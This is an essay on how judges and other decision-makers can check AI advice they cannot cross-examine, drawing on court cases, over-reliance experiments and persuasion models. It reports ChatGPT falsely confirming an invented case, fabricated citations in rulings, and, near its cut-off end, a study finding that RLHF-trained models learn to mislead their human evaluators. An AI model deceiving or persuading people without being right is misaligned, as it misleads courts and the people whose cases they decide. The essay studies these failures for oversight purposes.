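# AI advice that the decision-maker cannot cross-examine: how its justification can be checked

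## What it means to take advice from an AI that cannot be questioned

Judges, doctors and public officials now take advice from AI systems while keeping the final decision for themselves. The advice may be a score, a list of precedents, a draft, or a recommendation with several pages of reasons. A decision-maker who doubts a human expert can question the expert. In a courtroom, the opposing party can also question the expert, step by step and under challenge, to expose error, bias or dishonesty, which lawyers call cross-examination. No AI system can be cross-examined in the same sense, so checking its advice depends largely on what the system supplies along with it, and on whether a person can use that material to tell good advice from bad.

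*Absa Bank v Masina*, a South African judgment of August 2026, is a fairly ordinary example. The bank wanted to repossess a Mercedes-Benz after the account fell R98,204.30 into arrears. Masina, the borrower, answered that he had made manual payments after a debit order stopped, and that the bank had never credited them. Judge Wentzel-Thompson asked ChatGPT to reconcile the payments with the bank's ledger, concluded that the bank had credited them, and ordered Masina to return the car. *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* (Mawson, 2026) quotes the judge's disclosure: "I have interrogated this reconciliation and am satisfied that it is accurate."

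There is no sign that the reconciliation was wrong, and the judge had records to check it against. But if the bank had called an accountant to present the same table, Masina's side could have asked which statements the accountant had worked from, what happened to a payment that fitted two ledger entries, and whether anything was missing. Nobody could cross-examine ChatGPT, and the judge disclosed its use in the judgment, after the hearing was over. "Interrogated" is also ambiguous here. It could mean that the judge compared the figures with the original records or that the judge asked the chatbot further questions, which are very different checks.

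### How common this is

The best figures on judges come from the United States. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) emailed a short questionnaire in December 2025 to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active federal judges, drawn in proportion to the numbers of bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges. Of the 112 who replied, just over 60% had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily.

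Press coverage, such as PYMNTS's *Study Finds 60% of Federal Judges Incorporate AI in Court Work* (2026), turned this into a statement about all federal judges, which the numbers don't support. Linna, in Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026), calls a random sample a good foundation for extrapolating, and it is better than asking volunteers, but more than three quarters of the sample did not answer, and only six appeals judges did. If none of the 390 judges who did not answer had ever used an AI tool, the share of users in the sample would be about 14%. That is surely too low, but nobody knows whether judges who were keen on AI or those who avoided it out of worry were more likely to reply.

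How the judges used the tools matters more here than how many used them. The most common use was legal research, at 30%, followed by document review, at 15.5%. Only five judges ticked "inform decisions" and two ticked "make decisions". Those small numbers probably understate the tools' influence, since software that selects which precedents a judge reads also shapes the decision to some degree. Some judges also did not know what their staff were doing. Asked about other people in chambers, one wrote "I don't know". Another described a law clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, had an AI tool write one on the same question. Ten of the eleven cases in the AI version were fake.

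### What cross-examination tests, and what a machine has instead

The official notes to the US evidence rules, in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2013), give three factors for weighing a witness's testimony: perception, memory and narration (how the witness puts the matter into words). Lawyers sometimes add sincerity as a fourth, though the committee behind the notes thought it an aspect of the other three. *§ 31.02 Rationale for Hearsay Rule*, a commentary on North Carolina law, illustrates the factors with one sentence of testimony: "I saw the accused shoot the victim." The witness may have had only a split second to look, or may have left their glasses at home. The shooting may have happened ten years ago, and the witness's memory may since have become mixed with someone else's account. The witness may be lying. The witness may also not have used words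 in their ordinary sense, a concern about narration raised in the Advisory Committee on Evidence's *Preliminary Note on Hearsay*. A cross-examiner can question the witness about each of these, and the witness must answer in person and under oath.

The effectiveness of cross-examination is less certain than its reputation suggests. The committee's notes quote the jurist John Henry Wigmore's praise of it as the greatest legal engine for discovering truth, and then describe its effectiveness as a "belief, or perhaps hope". They also concede that much evidence that has not been cross-examined may be better than much that has. So AI advice is not bad just because it can't be cross-examined, but the decision-maker loses one familiar way of finding out whether it is.

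In *Machine Testimony* (2017), the legal scholar Andrea Roth found a machine counterpart for every item on the list but one. The counterpart of insincerity is falsehood by design. Volkswagen engineers programmed diesel cars to report misleading emissions during pollution tests. A system can also learn such behaviour in training without anyone intending it. In one experiment, robots foraging for food came to suppress signals that would have led other robots to it. The counterpart of faulty perception is analytical error. A software design error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, led to massive overdoses for six people, and a program that learns from too few examples may pick up a pattern that does not hold elsewhere.

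Unclear narration is the problem that carries over most directly to AI advice. Roth imagines an eyewitness who tells the police he is "damn sure" that he has picked out the robber. Under cross-examination, he would explain that he means about 80% certain. If he never testifies, the jury may take him to mean 99%. A diagnostic program that gives a cause of death as "most likely" creates the same ambiguity, and no one can question it later to find out what probability the phrase stands for.

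The exception is memory loss, which Roth thought machines might be incapable of. She was writing before chatbots, and the point looks weaker now. When a language model summarises a long case file and leaves out the one page that matters, the effect on the reader is much the same as if a witness had forgotten it, even if the failure would count as analytical error in Roth's scheme.

Machines therefore share most of the weaknesses that cross-examination is supposed to expose, but they cannot be cross-examined, as the committee that drafts the US evidence rules has remarked of AI. Roth argues that calling the programmer instead would not produce the real witness, because someone who designed a machine to observe and report events has not observed those events. She cites a US appeals court on a machine that tests blood for drugs. Its technicians could neither affirm nor deny that the blood contained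 any, because they could only refer to the data the machine had printed. An engineer can usefully explain how a system works in general but would know nothing about Masina's payments.

The difficulty is not unique to computers. In a later essay, *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, Roth groups machine output with information from animals and statements by people who are absent from court. She argues that cross-examination cannot expose the flaws in these sources, and that evidence law gives litigants too little means to scrutinise them.

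### Three situations

Some systems give a fixed output and cannot answer questions about it. In a case that Roth describes, US officers arrested Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado near the Mexican border in 2003, and prosecutors charged him with illegally re-entering the country. He said he had been on the Mexican side. An officer had read her position from a GPS device and typed the coordinates into Google Earth, which placed a digital tack north of the border. The appeals court accepted that the tack was a clear assertion and would have been classic hearsay if a person had placed it by hand, but admitted it because a mechanical process had produced it. Breath-alcohol readings and criminal risk scores also reach courts as fixed outputs. Anyone who doubts such an output has to check it by trying the device on cases with known answers, changing the inputs, or reading the code if its owner allows that.

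A chatbot does answer questions, which makes it look much more like a witness. In *Mavundla v MEC*, decided in January 2025, Judge Bezuidenhout of the KwaZulu-Natal High Court found that only two of the nine cases cited in an application for leave to appeal existed. She typed the citation of one of the missing cases, *Pieterse*, into ChatGPT. According to Moonstone's *AI in legal research under scrutiny after fake case citations*, ChatGPT falsely replied that the case existed and concerned the powers of the Public Protector, South Africa's ombudsman. She then asked whether the case dealt with the failure to bring certain councillors into the suit, the point for which the lawyers had cited it, and ChatGPT falsely answered that it did.

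Asking ChatGPT whether the case was real resembled a cross-examination, since a probing question followed a claim. It failed because the second answer came from the same process as the first, so the agreement between them was very weak evidence that the case was real. A human witness who invents a case has to keep the invention consistent with everything else the questioner might find out, and risks a perjury charge. A search of the law reports settled whether the case existed. Chatbots have improved greatly since, and a current one with access to a legal database might well have answered that there was no such case, but the judge would still have needed the search to know that this answer was right.

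Better models do not remove the difficulty, because they are good at answering fluently under pressure. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) describes how the appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky gave Claude Opus 4 the briefs and main precedents from a case he had argued in the US Supreme Court, then had it answer the justices' actual questions. It sometimes missed the point of a question, but Unikowsky concluded that a robot lawyer would be an above-average advocate there. An advocate's skill is to have a good answer ready for whichever side has hired them, which is rather different from what one wants in a witness. In November 2026, a lawyer in East St. Louis, Illinois, answered nearly all of a federal judge's questions by reading chatbot responses off his phone. *US judge bars use of AI in her courtroom* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that the judge, Nancy Rosenstengel,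 barred the practice from her courtroom. She could question the lawyer in person, but this told her little about where the answers came from. Further questions to a chatbot are worth asking when the reply points to something a person can read outside the conversation, such as a page in the file.

The parties are worst off when the judge takes the advice in private. The judge cannot cross-examine the AI, and the parties cannot object to advice they do not know about. They may have to infer its use from oddities in the ruling. Legalbrief's *Acting judge accused of using AI to prepare ruling* describes a South African appeal over a judgment that cited a case against Volkswagen as authority that emotional and developmental damage to children is irreparable. The appellant's lawyers found it strange that a car manufacturer should appear there, looked for the case, and found only a tax dispute.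 The appeal court reserved its decision, so the use of AI in that ruling remains an allegation for now. *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision Against You?* (Lee, 2026) recounts a March 2026 newspaper report that a Quebec judge had used AI to write a judgment containing invented case law. The province's courts responded with joint guidelines.

An outsider can find invented citations, but would find no trace of a private summary that biased the judge's view of the facts. The situations also overlap, since in *Masina* the adviser was a chatbot and the judge consulted it alone.

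### Responsibility is not accuracy

In all these cases, the judge had no legal duty to follow the advice. People often offer this as reassurance, and it does settle who answers for the decision. In the 2026 South African case *FJL v TGO*, Judge Ingrid Opperman wrote, in a line Mawson quotes, "Responsibility for accuracy in all respects rests with the author." A federal court in Nevada went further in *Phillips v. Parlade*. A litigant had sued a state judge for allegedly relying wholly on AI to issue a ruling, arguing that a ruling made without human thought was not a judicial act. The federal judge dismissed the suit because issuing rulings is a normal judicial function, so the state judge had immunity even if the allegation was true. Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order Is Covered by Judicial Immunity* (2026) notes that an appeal or a disciplinary complaint remains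 possible.

A judge may be fully responsible for a decision and still have no practical way to tell that the advice behind it was wrong. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, studied the rules and guidelines on AI in the New York courts and found that they repeatedly impose a duty of careful review where they need evidence of how often the tools fail and none exists. How well review works depends on the kind of error. Anyone can detect a fabricated citation by looking it up, but when the tool misses a controlling precedent, nothing in the text points to the gap, and a judge who wants to be sure of catching it has to redo the research.

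Ignoring the adviser also carries a risk, because a judge who rejects all AI advice on principle will reject some correct readings of the law. In the experiment in *Judge AI* (2026), a language model decided the same cases as a group of human judges, under nearly identical conditions, and followed the law more accurately than they did. It is debatable whether this made the model the better judge, since its formalism closely matched that of a group of students, and few people would want students as judges.

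### Explanation, justification, verification, over-reliance

Four terms need defining, and an invented variation on *Masina* can illustrate all of them. Suppose a program matches each of the borrower's payments to a ledger entry of the same amount, ignoring the dates, and its output accurately describes this method. That description is an explanation, meaning an account of how the adviser reached its advice. The explanation may be true even though the advice is wrong, for instance because two payments of the same size went to different accounts.

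A justification is whatever the adviser supplies to show that the advice is right. Here it might be a table that lists every payment beside its ledger entry, with the date, reference number and bank statement page. An explanation can serve as a justification, and the statement about matching amounts would at least warn an alert reader, but the table shows more directly that the advice is right, without explaining how the program works.

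Verification means finding out whether a particular piece of advice is correct, ideally with less work than deciding the matter unaided. The judge verifies the table by comparing its entries with the pages it cites. This is quick for the payments in the table, but it won't reveal a payment the program left out. To catch that, the judge has to go through the bank statements and look for payments missing from the table.

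Over-reliance is following the adviser when it is wrong. If the program left out a payment and the judge adopts its table, the judge has over-relied. If the table was complete, adopting it without looking was careless but was not over-reliance in this sense. The judge's behavior looks the same in both cases, so only someone who knows the right answer can tell them apart. Courts seldom know it, so most of what researchers know about over-reliance comes from experiments on questions whose answers they had in advance.

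## Why an explanation helps only if it makes the advice easier to check

In early experiments, people who saw an AI's recommendation together with an explanation did better than people working alone, on tasks from spotting fake hotel reviews to estimating house prices. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that in nearly all of these studies the AI would have done better without the people. In one study of fake reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and people advised by the AI 74.6%. The explanations might have helped people think, or might only have made them agree more often with a machine that was usually right.

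Bansal and colleagues set up a fairer test. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers and picked questions that the AI answered about as accurately as people did. The three tasks were judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the US law school admission test. The similar accuracy left room for complementary performance, in which person and adviser together do better than either alone, and this happened on all three tasks. On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82%, the AI 84%, and people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence 89%. Adding an explanation did not significantly improve accuracy, even when a human expert had written it. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

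Fok and Weld, two of the study's co-authors, later proposed a reason. Their paper *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Most of the explanations that researchers had tried described how the system reached its output, for instance by listing the factors that weighed most, and a reader can know this without knowing whether the output is right. Fok and Weld think it matters less for a single decision whether such a description is faithful. Their claim covers only people deciding individual cases with AI advice, and an engineer looking for faults in the system may find the same explanations very useful.

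### Finding an answer and checking one

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. Suppose an AI is asked whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit, and it answers yes. Given only that answer, a person must either trust it blindly or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall. This takes far less time than searching for a path, which the person has to do only if the drawn path is wrong.

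They compare the drawn path to a certificate, which in computer science is a piece of extra information that lets a checker confirm an answer quickly. One standard problem asks whether three colours are enough to colour a graph, a set of dots joined by lines, so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. A graph of 100 dots has 3^100 possible colourings, roughly a 5 followed by 47 zeros, and finding a valid one probably takes a search that grows exponentially with the size of the graph. Anyone who receives a finished colouring can check it by looking at each line once. (Interactive proofs, in which the checker also puts questions to the prover, extend the idea.)

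A certificate of this kind can show that a solution exists, but not that there is none. If the drawn path runs through a wall, the path is bad, but the maze may still have another way out. If the AI answers that there is no way out, no path can prove it. An unbroken line of wall that cuts the entrance off from the exit would, but for many problems nobody knows a short certificate for the answer "no". Similarly, a judge can confirm that a precedent exists by reading one page, but can't confirm in the same way that there is none.

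A small change to the question can also make a certificate worthless. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the AI must pick the exit with the shortest route. A path to the recommended exit proves that someone can reach it, but gives no information about the other two. They conjecture that drawing the shortest path to each exit would solve the problem. That seems right if the maze has no loops, because each exit then has only one route. In a maze with loops, the person would still have to trust that no shorter route exists. A judge who asks an AI for the best reading of a statute has a similar problem, since a sound argument for one reading does not show that the other readings are worse.

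The same form of explanation can make one answer easy to check but not another. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, and the AI answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence in a trustworthy encyclopedia, the user can check the answer at a glance. If someone asks whether a film review is favourable, the AI might say yes and highlight the opening praise for the special effects. The highlighting is accurate, but the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible, so the user still has to read the whole review to check the answer.

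Earlier research by Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis, which Fok and Weld cite, found something similar in groups of people. To solve a puzzle or mathematical problem, a group needs only one member with the right answer, provided that this member can demonstrate it and the others know enough to recognise a correct solution. Matters of judgment, such as whether to grant a loan, may allow no such demonstration. Legal work contains both kinds of question. An accountant could demonstrate to a judge whether the bank in *Masina* credited a payment, but the proper length of a prison sentence cannot be demonstrated in this way.

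### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five maze studies with 731 people in total, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Participants had to pick the true exit out of four. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had scored alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw a highlighted path, which ran through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

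The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares but made no difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected an effect in the 25 by 25 mazes too. Their explanation is that people compare the effort of checking the path with the effort of solving the maze themselves, and with simply agreeing, which takes no effort. Tracing somebody else's path through a small maze saves almost no effort, so the explanation gives people little reason to check.

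The same path written out in words (such as "left, up, right") contains the same information, but the reader has to map it onto the maze step by step. At every maze size, people given the written path over-relied about as much as people given no explanation. People also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. These results suggest that a judge would find a table of payments with page references much more useful than two pages of prose with the same content, and that a busy judge will check less.

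In one version, the highlighted path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and over-reliance fell to 0%. Only 15 people saw that version, and the design seems impractical because a program that can detect the crossing could withhold the answer. The result does show that these people would not knowingly follow wrong advice. All the explanations were also ideal in that every wrong answer came with a visibly broken path. A bad legal argument may have no visible break, and lawyers often disagree about whether a given step is allowed.

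### Twenty-nine results

Fok and Weld compared their theory with 29 results from 25 papers. For each, they recorded whether the explanation enabled verification and whether the team achieved complementary performance. Neither happened in 21 of the results. Both happened in five: a trivia game, factual questions answered from Wikipedia, the mazes, and two sets of multiple-choice questions that people could discuss with the AI. In the other three, which include two of Bansal's tasks, teams achieved complementary performance even though the explanations did not enable verification. People who received the advice without explanations also achieved it in those three.

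The perfect fit is partly a reason for suspicion, because Fok and Weld sorted the tasks themselves when the results were already known. They describe no safeguard, such as asking someone unaware of the results to do the sorting. Some of the classifications are close calls. In two of the experiments, people answered multiple-choice questions about long texts with the help of written rationales. Fok and Weld classed the fixed rationales as not enabling verification and the interactive ones as enabling it. The interaction may well justify separating them, but someone who did not know the results could easily have put them together.

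Some of the five successes are also weaker than a tick in a table suggests. In the trivia experiment, from *What can AI do for me?* (Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018), people played Quizbowl, a game in which players may interrupt a question as soon as they think they know the answer. Feng and Boyd-Graber used a regression to estimate how much each kind of explanation raised players' accuracy. Bansal and colleagues, including Fok and Weld, had earlier listed this experiment as showing no complementary performance, because the AI outperformed top players. They also noted that the experiment lacked an exact score for the AI on the questions used, so we can't tell whether the teams beat the AI.

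The Wikipedia questions come from *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020). The researchers chose questions so that the AI was right half the time, and participants could only accept or reject its answers. People who read the relevant passage on a screen made the right choice 77.6% of the time, compared with 68.1% for people who heard the answer and a confidence figure. The gain is substantial, but rejecting a wrong answer counted as a success even though the question stayed unanswered, and no group worked without the AI. The researchers had also removed questions on which the AI was right but its explanation failed to justify the answer, which is where people would be most likely to reject good advice. Participants who read the passage still accepted 30% of the wrong answers.

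The gain in accuracy in the maze studies came from an exploratory analysis that compared highlighted paths with bare suggestions, not with people working alone. The 29 results are therefore consistent with the theory but test it only weakly. The maze studies are better evidence because they directly varied how much effort checking took, and over-reliance mostly changed as the theory predicts.

### How good a check has to be

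The gap in accuracy between the AI and the person could instead account for many of the 21 failures. When the AI is far more accurate, as in the study of fake reviews, complementary performance is hard to reach whatever explanation the AI gives. A simple model shows how hard it is.

Let *a* be the probability that the adviser is right and *h* the probability that the person would be right alone. The person checks each piece of advice, follows it if it passes, and otherwise decides the case unaided. The check catches wrong advice at rate *d* and wrongly rejects good advice at rate *f*. The team can then end up with the right answer in three ways. The adviser is right and the advice passes, with probability *a*(1 − *f*). Or the adviser is right, the person rejects the advice and finds the right answer anyway, with probability *afh*. Or the adviser is wrong, the person notices and gets the case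 right, with probability (1 − *a*)*dh*. Adding these gives:

team accuracy = a(1 − f) + afh + (1 − a)dh

In this case, the adviser is right 80% of the time and the person is right 75% of the time.

| Check | Catches wrong advice (d) | Rejects good advice (f) | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, always follow | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| Good | 0.9 | 0.05 | 92.5% |
| Misses most errors | 0.2 | 0.05 | 82% |
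| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 77.5% |
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 95% |

The coin toss leaves the team worse off than the adviser alone, because it replaces advice at random with the person's slightly weaker judgment. Rearranging the formula shows that the team beats the adviser when *d*/*f* exceeds [*a*/(1 − *a*)] × [(1 − *h*)/*h*]. For the numbers above, this threshold is about 1.3, so a check only a little better than chance is enough. For the study of fake reviews, it is about 6.4. If the adviser is right 99% of the time and the person 75%, the threshold is 33, and someone who rejects more than about 3% of the good advice will make the results worse even if they catch every error. The more accurate the adviser is, the better the check must be, and above all it must rarely reject good advice.

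The formula assumes that the person's chance *h* of deciding a case correctly doesn't depend on whether the adviser got it wrong or on what the check found. In practice, cases that are hard for the adviser are often hard for the person too. Suppose the person still scores 75% overall but only 40% on the cases that the adviser gets wrong. The good check then brings the team to about 87% instead of 92.5%. Bansal and colleagues saw something like this in their book-review task. The AI was right on few of the reviews that people found hard, and its advice helped less on this task than on the other two.

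### Later experiments

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that can be used to estimate how often people accept wrong answers and how often they reject correct ones. In the study, 162 people judged answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from science news articles, 70% of which were correct. One group could open the full article, another saw the three passages that a search program ranked as most relevant, and a third saw an explanation by a language model that the researchers had told to justify the answer. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. It was 85.7% with the full article, 83.1% with the passages and 80.8% with the explanation. The share of answers accepted did differ significantly, at 71.5%, 64.7% and 86.5% respectively. These figures imply the following approximate rates.

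| What people saw | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Seconds per correct judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 74% | 9% | 45.8 |
| Retrieved passages | 81% | 16% | 33.0 |
| AI explanation | 40% | 2% | 25.4 |

People who saw the AI explanations decided fastest but accepted most of the wrong advice. With these rates, and again with *a* at 80% and *h* at 75%, the model gives a team accuracy of about 89% for the article and for the passages, and 86% for the explanations. If the adviser were right 95% of the time, people who saw passages would reject so much good advice that the team would do slightly worse than the adviser alone, while the explanations would bring team accuracy to 96%. This calculation is rough, since people would probably reject less advice once they learned how good the adviser was. Still, it shows that the justification that best exposes errors does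 not always give the highest team accuracy.

Sources also helped in other recent studies, but the findings differ on how much harm explanations do. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People over-relied less when they saw sources, or when a wrong explanation contained visible inconsistencies. In the fact-checking study in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations did not increase over-reliance, and participants often used the evidence to spot explanations that were persuasive but misleading.

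In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) scored seven models on how well a reader could tell their right answers from their wrong ones after seeing the justification. The more accurate models tended to score lower, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to catch. The score gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, and to cases that readers judge correctly and incorrectly without the justification, so a reader who accepts everything gets only 50%. Most of the readers were language models. In a smaller trial, 19 students judged answers to competition mathematics problems and were correct 83.6% of the time without the justification and 80.9% with it. The difference was about four judgments, so the trial offers little evidence that the justifications did harm and no sign that they helped.

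Simpler wording, numbered steps and more cautious phrasing did not reliably raise the score, but two other methods did. For mathematics, Zhu and colleagues compared the answer with several other attempts and marked the differences. For factual questions, they had a stronger model check each claim and flag the doubtful ones. Both methods add information that the original justification did not contain, much as a search of the law reports did for the judge in *Mavundla*.

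### Two ways to grade reliance

All these experiments count reliance as appropriate when a person accepts right advice and rejects wrong advice. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance. It is convenient in an experiment but awkward as a standard for how people should act. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applications with identical details and identical AI advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By the outcome-graded standard, the bank was right to follow the advice on the first loan and wrong to follow it on the second, although nobody could have told the two applications apart.

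They prefer what they call strategy-graded reliance, under which a person should follow the adviser when it can be expected to do better than the person would alone, and not otherwise. If the adviser is right 99.999% of the time and the person 60%, the person should follow it when unsure, and has done nothing wrong if the advice turns out to be mistaken. The expectation can draw on more than the adviser's overall accuracy. For example, someone who knows that an adviser hardly ever gives a false "yes" can accept every "yes" and check only the "no" answers.

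Good reliance in the outcome-graded sense does not guarantee good decisions either. In another of their examples, an AI labels only 10% of images correctly, but its explanations let people always tell whether it is right. Avery is 80% accurate alone and Blake is 50% accurate. Both follow all the correct advice and reject all the incorrect advice, so their reliance is equally appropriate. The formula above, with *d* = 1 and *f* = 0, gives 82% for Avery and 55% for Blake. Even a very poor adviser helps when its advice is easy to check, but the result still depends mostly on how accurate the person is without it.

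The strategy-graded standard seems fairer to a judge, who has to act before anyone knows the outcome. It does require estimates of how often the adviser is right on similar questions and how often the judge would be right alone. Someone could measure both for a reconciliation of bank payments, but most disputed questions of law have no agreed right answers to measure them against.

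## How advice can persuade without being right

In the maze studies, every wrong suggestion came with a path that visibly ran through a wall, and nobody had tried to hide the fault. Wrong advice may be much harder to recognise when the adviser gains from people's agreement, or when the adviser's makers have shaped it by keeping whatever people agreed with. For decades, economists have studied advisers with an interest in the outcome, and one of their best-known examples concerns a judge.

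### Persuading a judge without lying

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible, whether or not the defendants are guilty. The judge wants to get each case right and minds wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally, so she convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order and whom to subpoena. The judge knows how he set up the investigation, and the law requires him to report its full result.

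Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone, since each defendant is 70% likely to be innocent. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor can get more convictions with a test that flags every guilty defendant and some innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it flags all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent, and it clears the other 40. The judge can work out that a flagged defendant is exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so she convicts all 60, half of whom are innocent. If she preferred to acquit in a tie, the prosecutor would only need a test that flags slightly fewer innocent people.

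The prosecutor has not lied, and the judge has reasoned correctly. Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability from evidence, requires only that her revised beliefs average out to the 30% she started with. They do, because she puts the probability of guilt at 50% in 60 cases and at zero in the other 40. The prosecutor can still choose a test that brings as many cases as possible just up to the probability at which she convicts.

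The investigation does not make her decisions more accurate. Without it, she acquits all 100 defendants, which is right for the 70 who are innocent and wrong for the 30 who are guilty. With it, she correctly convicts the 30 guilty defendants and acquits 40 innocent ones, but wrongly convicts the other 30. She is right 70% of the time either way, although the investigation raises the conviction rate from zero to 60%.

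The harm depends on the judge's standard. If she convicts only when her belief that a defendant is guilty reaches *t*, the 30 guilty defendants must make up at least a share *t* of everyone the test flags, so the prosecutor gets at most 30/*t* convictions per 100 defendants.

| Belief needed to convict | Convictions per 100 defendants | Innocent people convicted | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|---|
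| 50% | 60 | 30 | 70% |
| 60% | 50 | 20 | 80% |
| 75% | 40 | 10 | 90% |
| 90% | 33.3 | 3.3 | 96.7% |
| 100% | 30 | 0 | 100% |

Real judges probably mind convicting the innocent more than acquitting the guilty. Robertson finds that the prosecutor still gains when this aversion is extreme, as long as he does not underestimate it. In the example above, a prosecutor who aims to make the judge 50% sure of guilt gets no convictions if the judge demands 60%.

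Whether a high standard helps the judge depends on why she has it. If she demands 90% because she thinks a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the investigation doesn't benefit her, since the 3.3 wrongful convictions it causes are as bad to her as the 30 wrongful acquittals it prevents. But a judge who minds the two errors equally, and can commit in advance to convicting only at 90%, gains a great deal, because the prosecutor then has to design a better test. This works only if he knows her standard and better evidence is available.

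### Cheap talk, disclosure and a single check

Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor must report honestly. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) drops that requirement. Their adviser can say anything without penalty, whatever he knows, and the listener cannot check it. Economists call this cheap talk. Here, the prosecutor would call every defendant guilty, and the judge, who knows this, would ignore him and acquit everyone. Cheap talk is informative only to the extent that the adviser and the listener want the same thing.

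In models that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published separately in 1981, the adviser can withhold information but cannot falsify it. Suppose a company has a test report that grades its product from 1 to 5, and all grades are equally likely. If every company withheld its report, a judge would assume the average grade, 3, so companies with a 4 or a 5 would do better to disclose theirs. The judge would then assume an average of 2 for the companies that stayed silent, so those with a 3 would disclose as well. Those with a 2 would disclose next, and the judge could then infer that any company still silent had a 1.

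The argument fails if the judge does not know whether there is a report, and she is often in that position with an AI adviser. If a chatbot reads a file of 3,000 pages and cites four that favour the bank, she can't tell whether it also found pages that favour the borrower, so she has no reason to treat the absence of such pages as suspicious. She can spot omissions more easily when she knows what the full record should contain. In a case like *Masina*, a payments table with nothing for March would look suspicious, because the account must have had a statement for March. An opposing adviser who looks for the missing pages also helps.

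Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein's *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004) concerns a listener who has time to check only one item. Suppose a claim rests on two grounds, the strength of each is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the claim should be accepted if the two strengths add up to at least 1. A listener who checks one ground at random, and accepts the claim if its strength is at least a half, will be wrong a quarter of the time. If she lets the speaker choose which ground to show her, and accepts only if its strength is at least two thirds, she will be wrong a sixth of the time. The speaker always shows the stronger ground, so if it is weak, she can infer that the other is even weaker. A judge with time to read only one cited page would therefore do well to ask for the best one and hold it to a high standard.

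### An adviser with no stake in the case

None of these models fits an AI adviser exactly. Chatbots have invented precedents, so the judge cannot count on honest reporting. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* covers an intermediate case, in which a central bank's report is sometimes genuine and sometimes whatever the country's leader wants.

Suppose one in ten of the prosecutor's reports is "guilty" regardless of the evidence, and the judge cannot tell which. After a report of guilt, she is then only about 47% sure the defendant is guilty, so she acquits everyone. To persuade her again, the prosecutor has to report guilt for fewer innocent people in the genuine reports, about 37% instead of 43%. Occasional fabrication pushes an adviser to make the rest of the advice more accurate in this way only if the judge knows how often it happens, and few judges know that about a chatbot.

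The judge in the example also knows how the prosecutor designed his test and what the possible facts are. Nobody can fully describe how a language model selects what to mention. In *Bayesian persuasion*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli applied the judge-and-prosecutor model to persuasive AI, and he expects that defining the set of possible states of the world will be practically impossible in most cases.

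The judge fares badly because somebody has selected the reports for their effect on her. Developers make the same kind of selection when they train an AI system on human approval. The system may have no preference about who wins, whereas the prosecutor wants convictions, but the arithmetic would be the same even if nobody had intended the selection.

*Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal, 2025) describes an inexperienced prosecutor who knows that the court convicts 40% of defendants but not what share are guilty. If zealous predecessors won all those convictions with investigations like the one above, half of the convicted were innocent and only 20% of all defendants are guilty. If the evidence was always conclusive, 40% are guilty. The conviction rate is consistent with both possibilities. A model that learns from approval likewise has a record of what people accepted but cannot infer from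 it how often they were right.

### Training on approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train a model on human approval. People rate the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers adjust the first model to earn higher predicted ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how this training affects the people who evaluate the outputs.

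The study used two small models. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it. Participants earned more for correct judgments. Each group judged outputs produced before and after the training for 250 questions, without knowing which were which.

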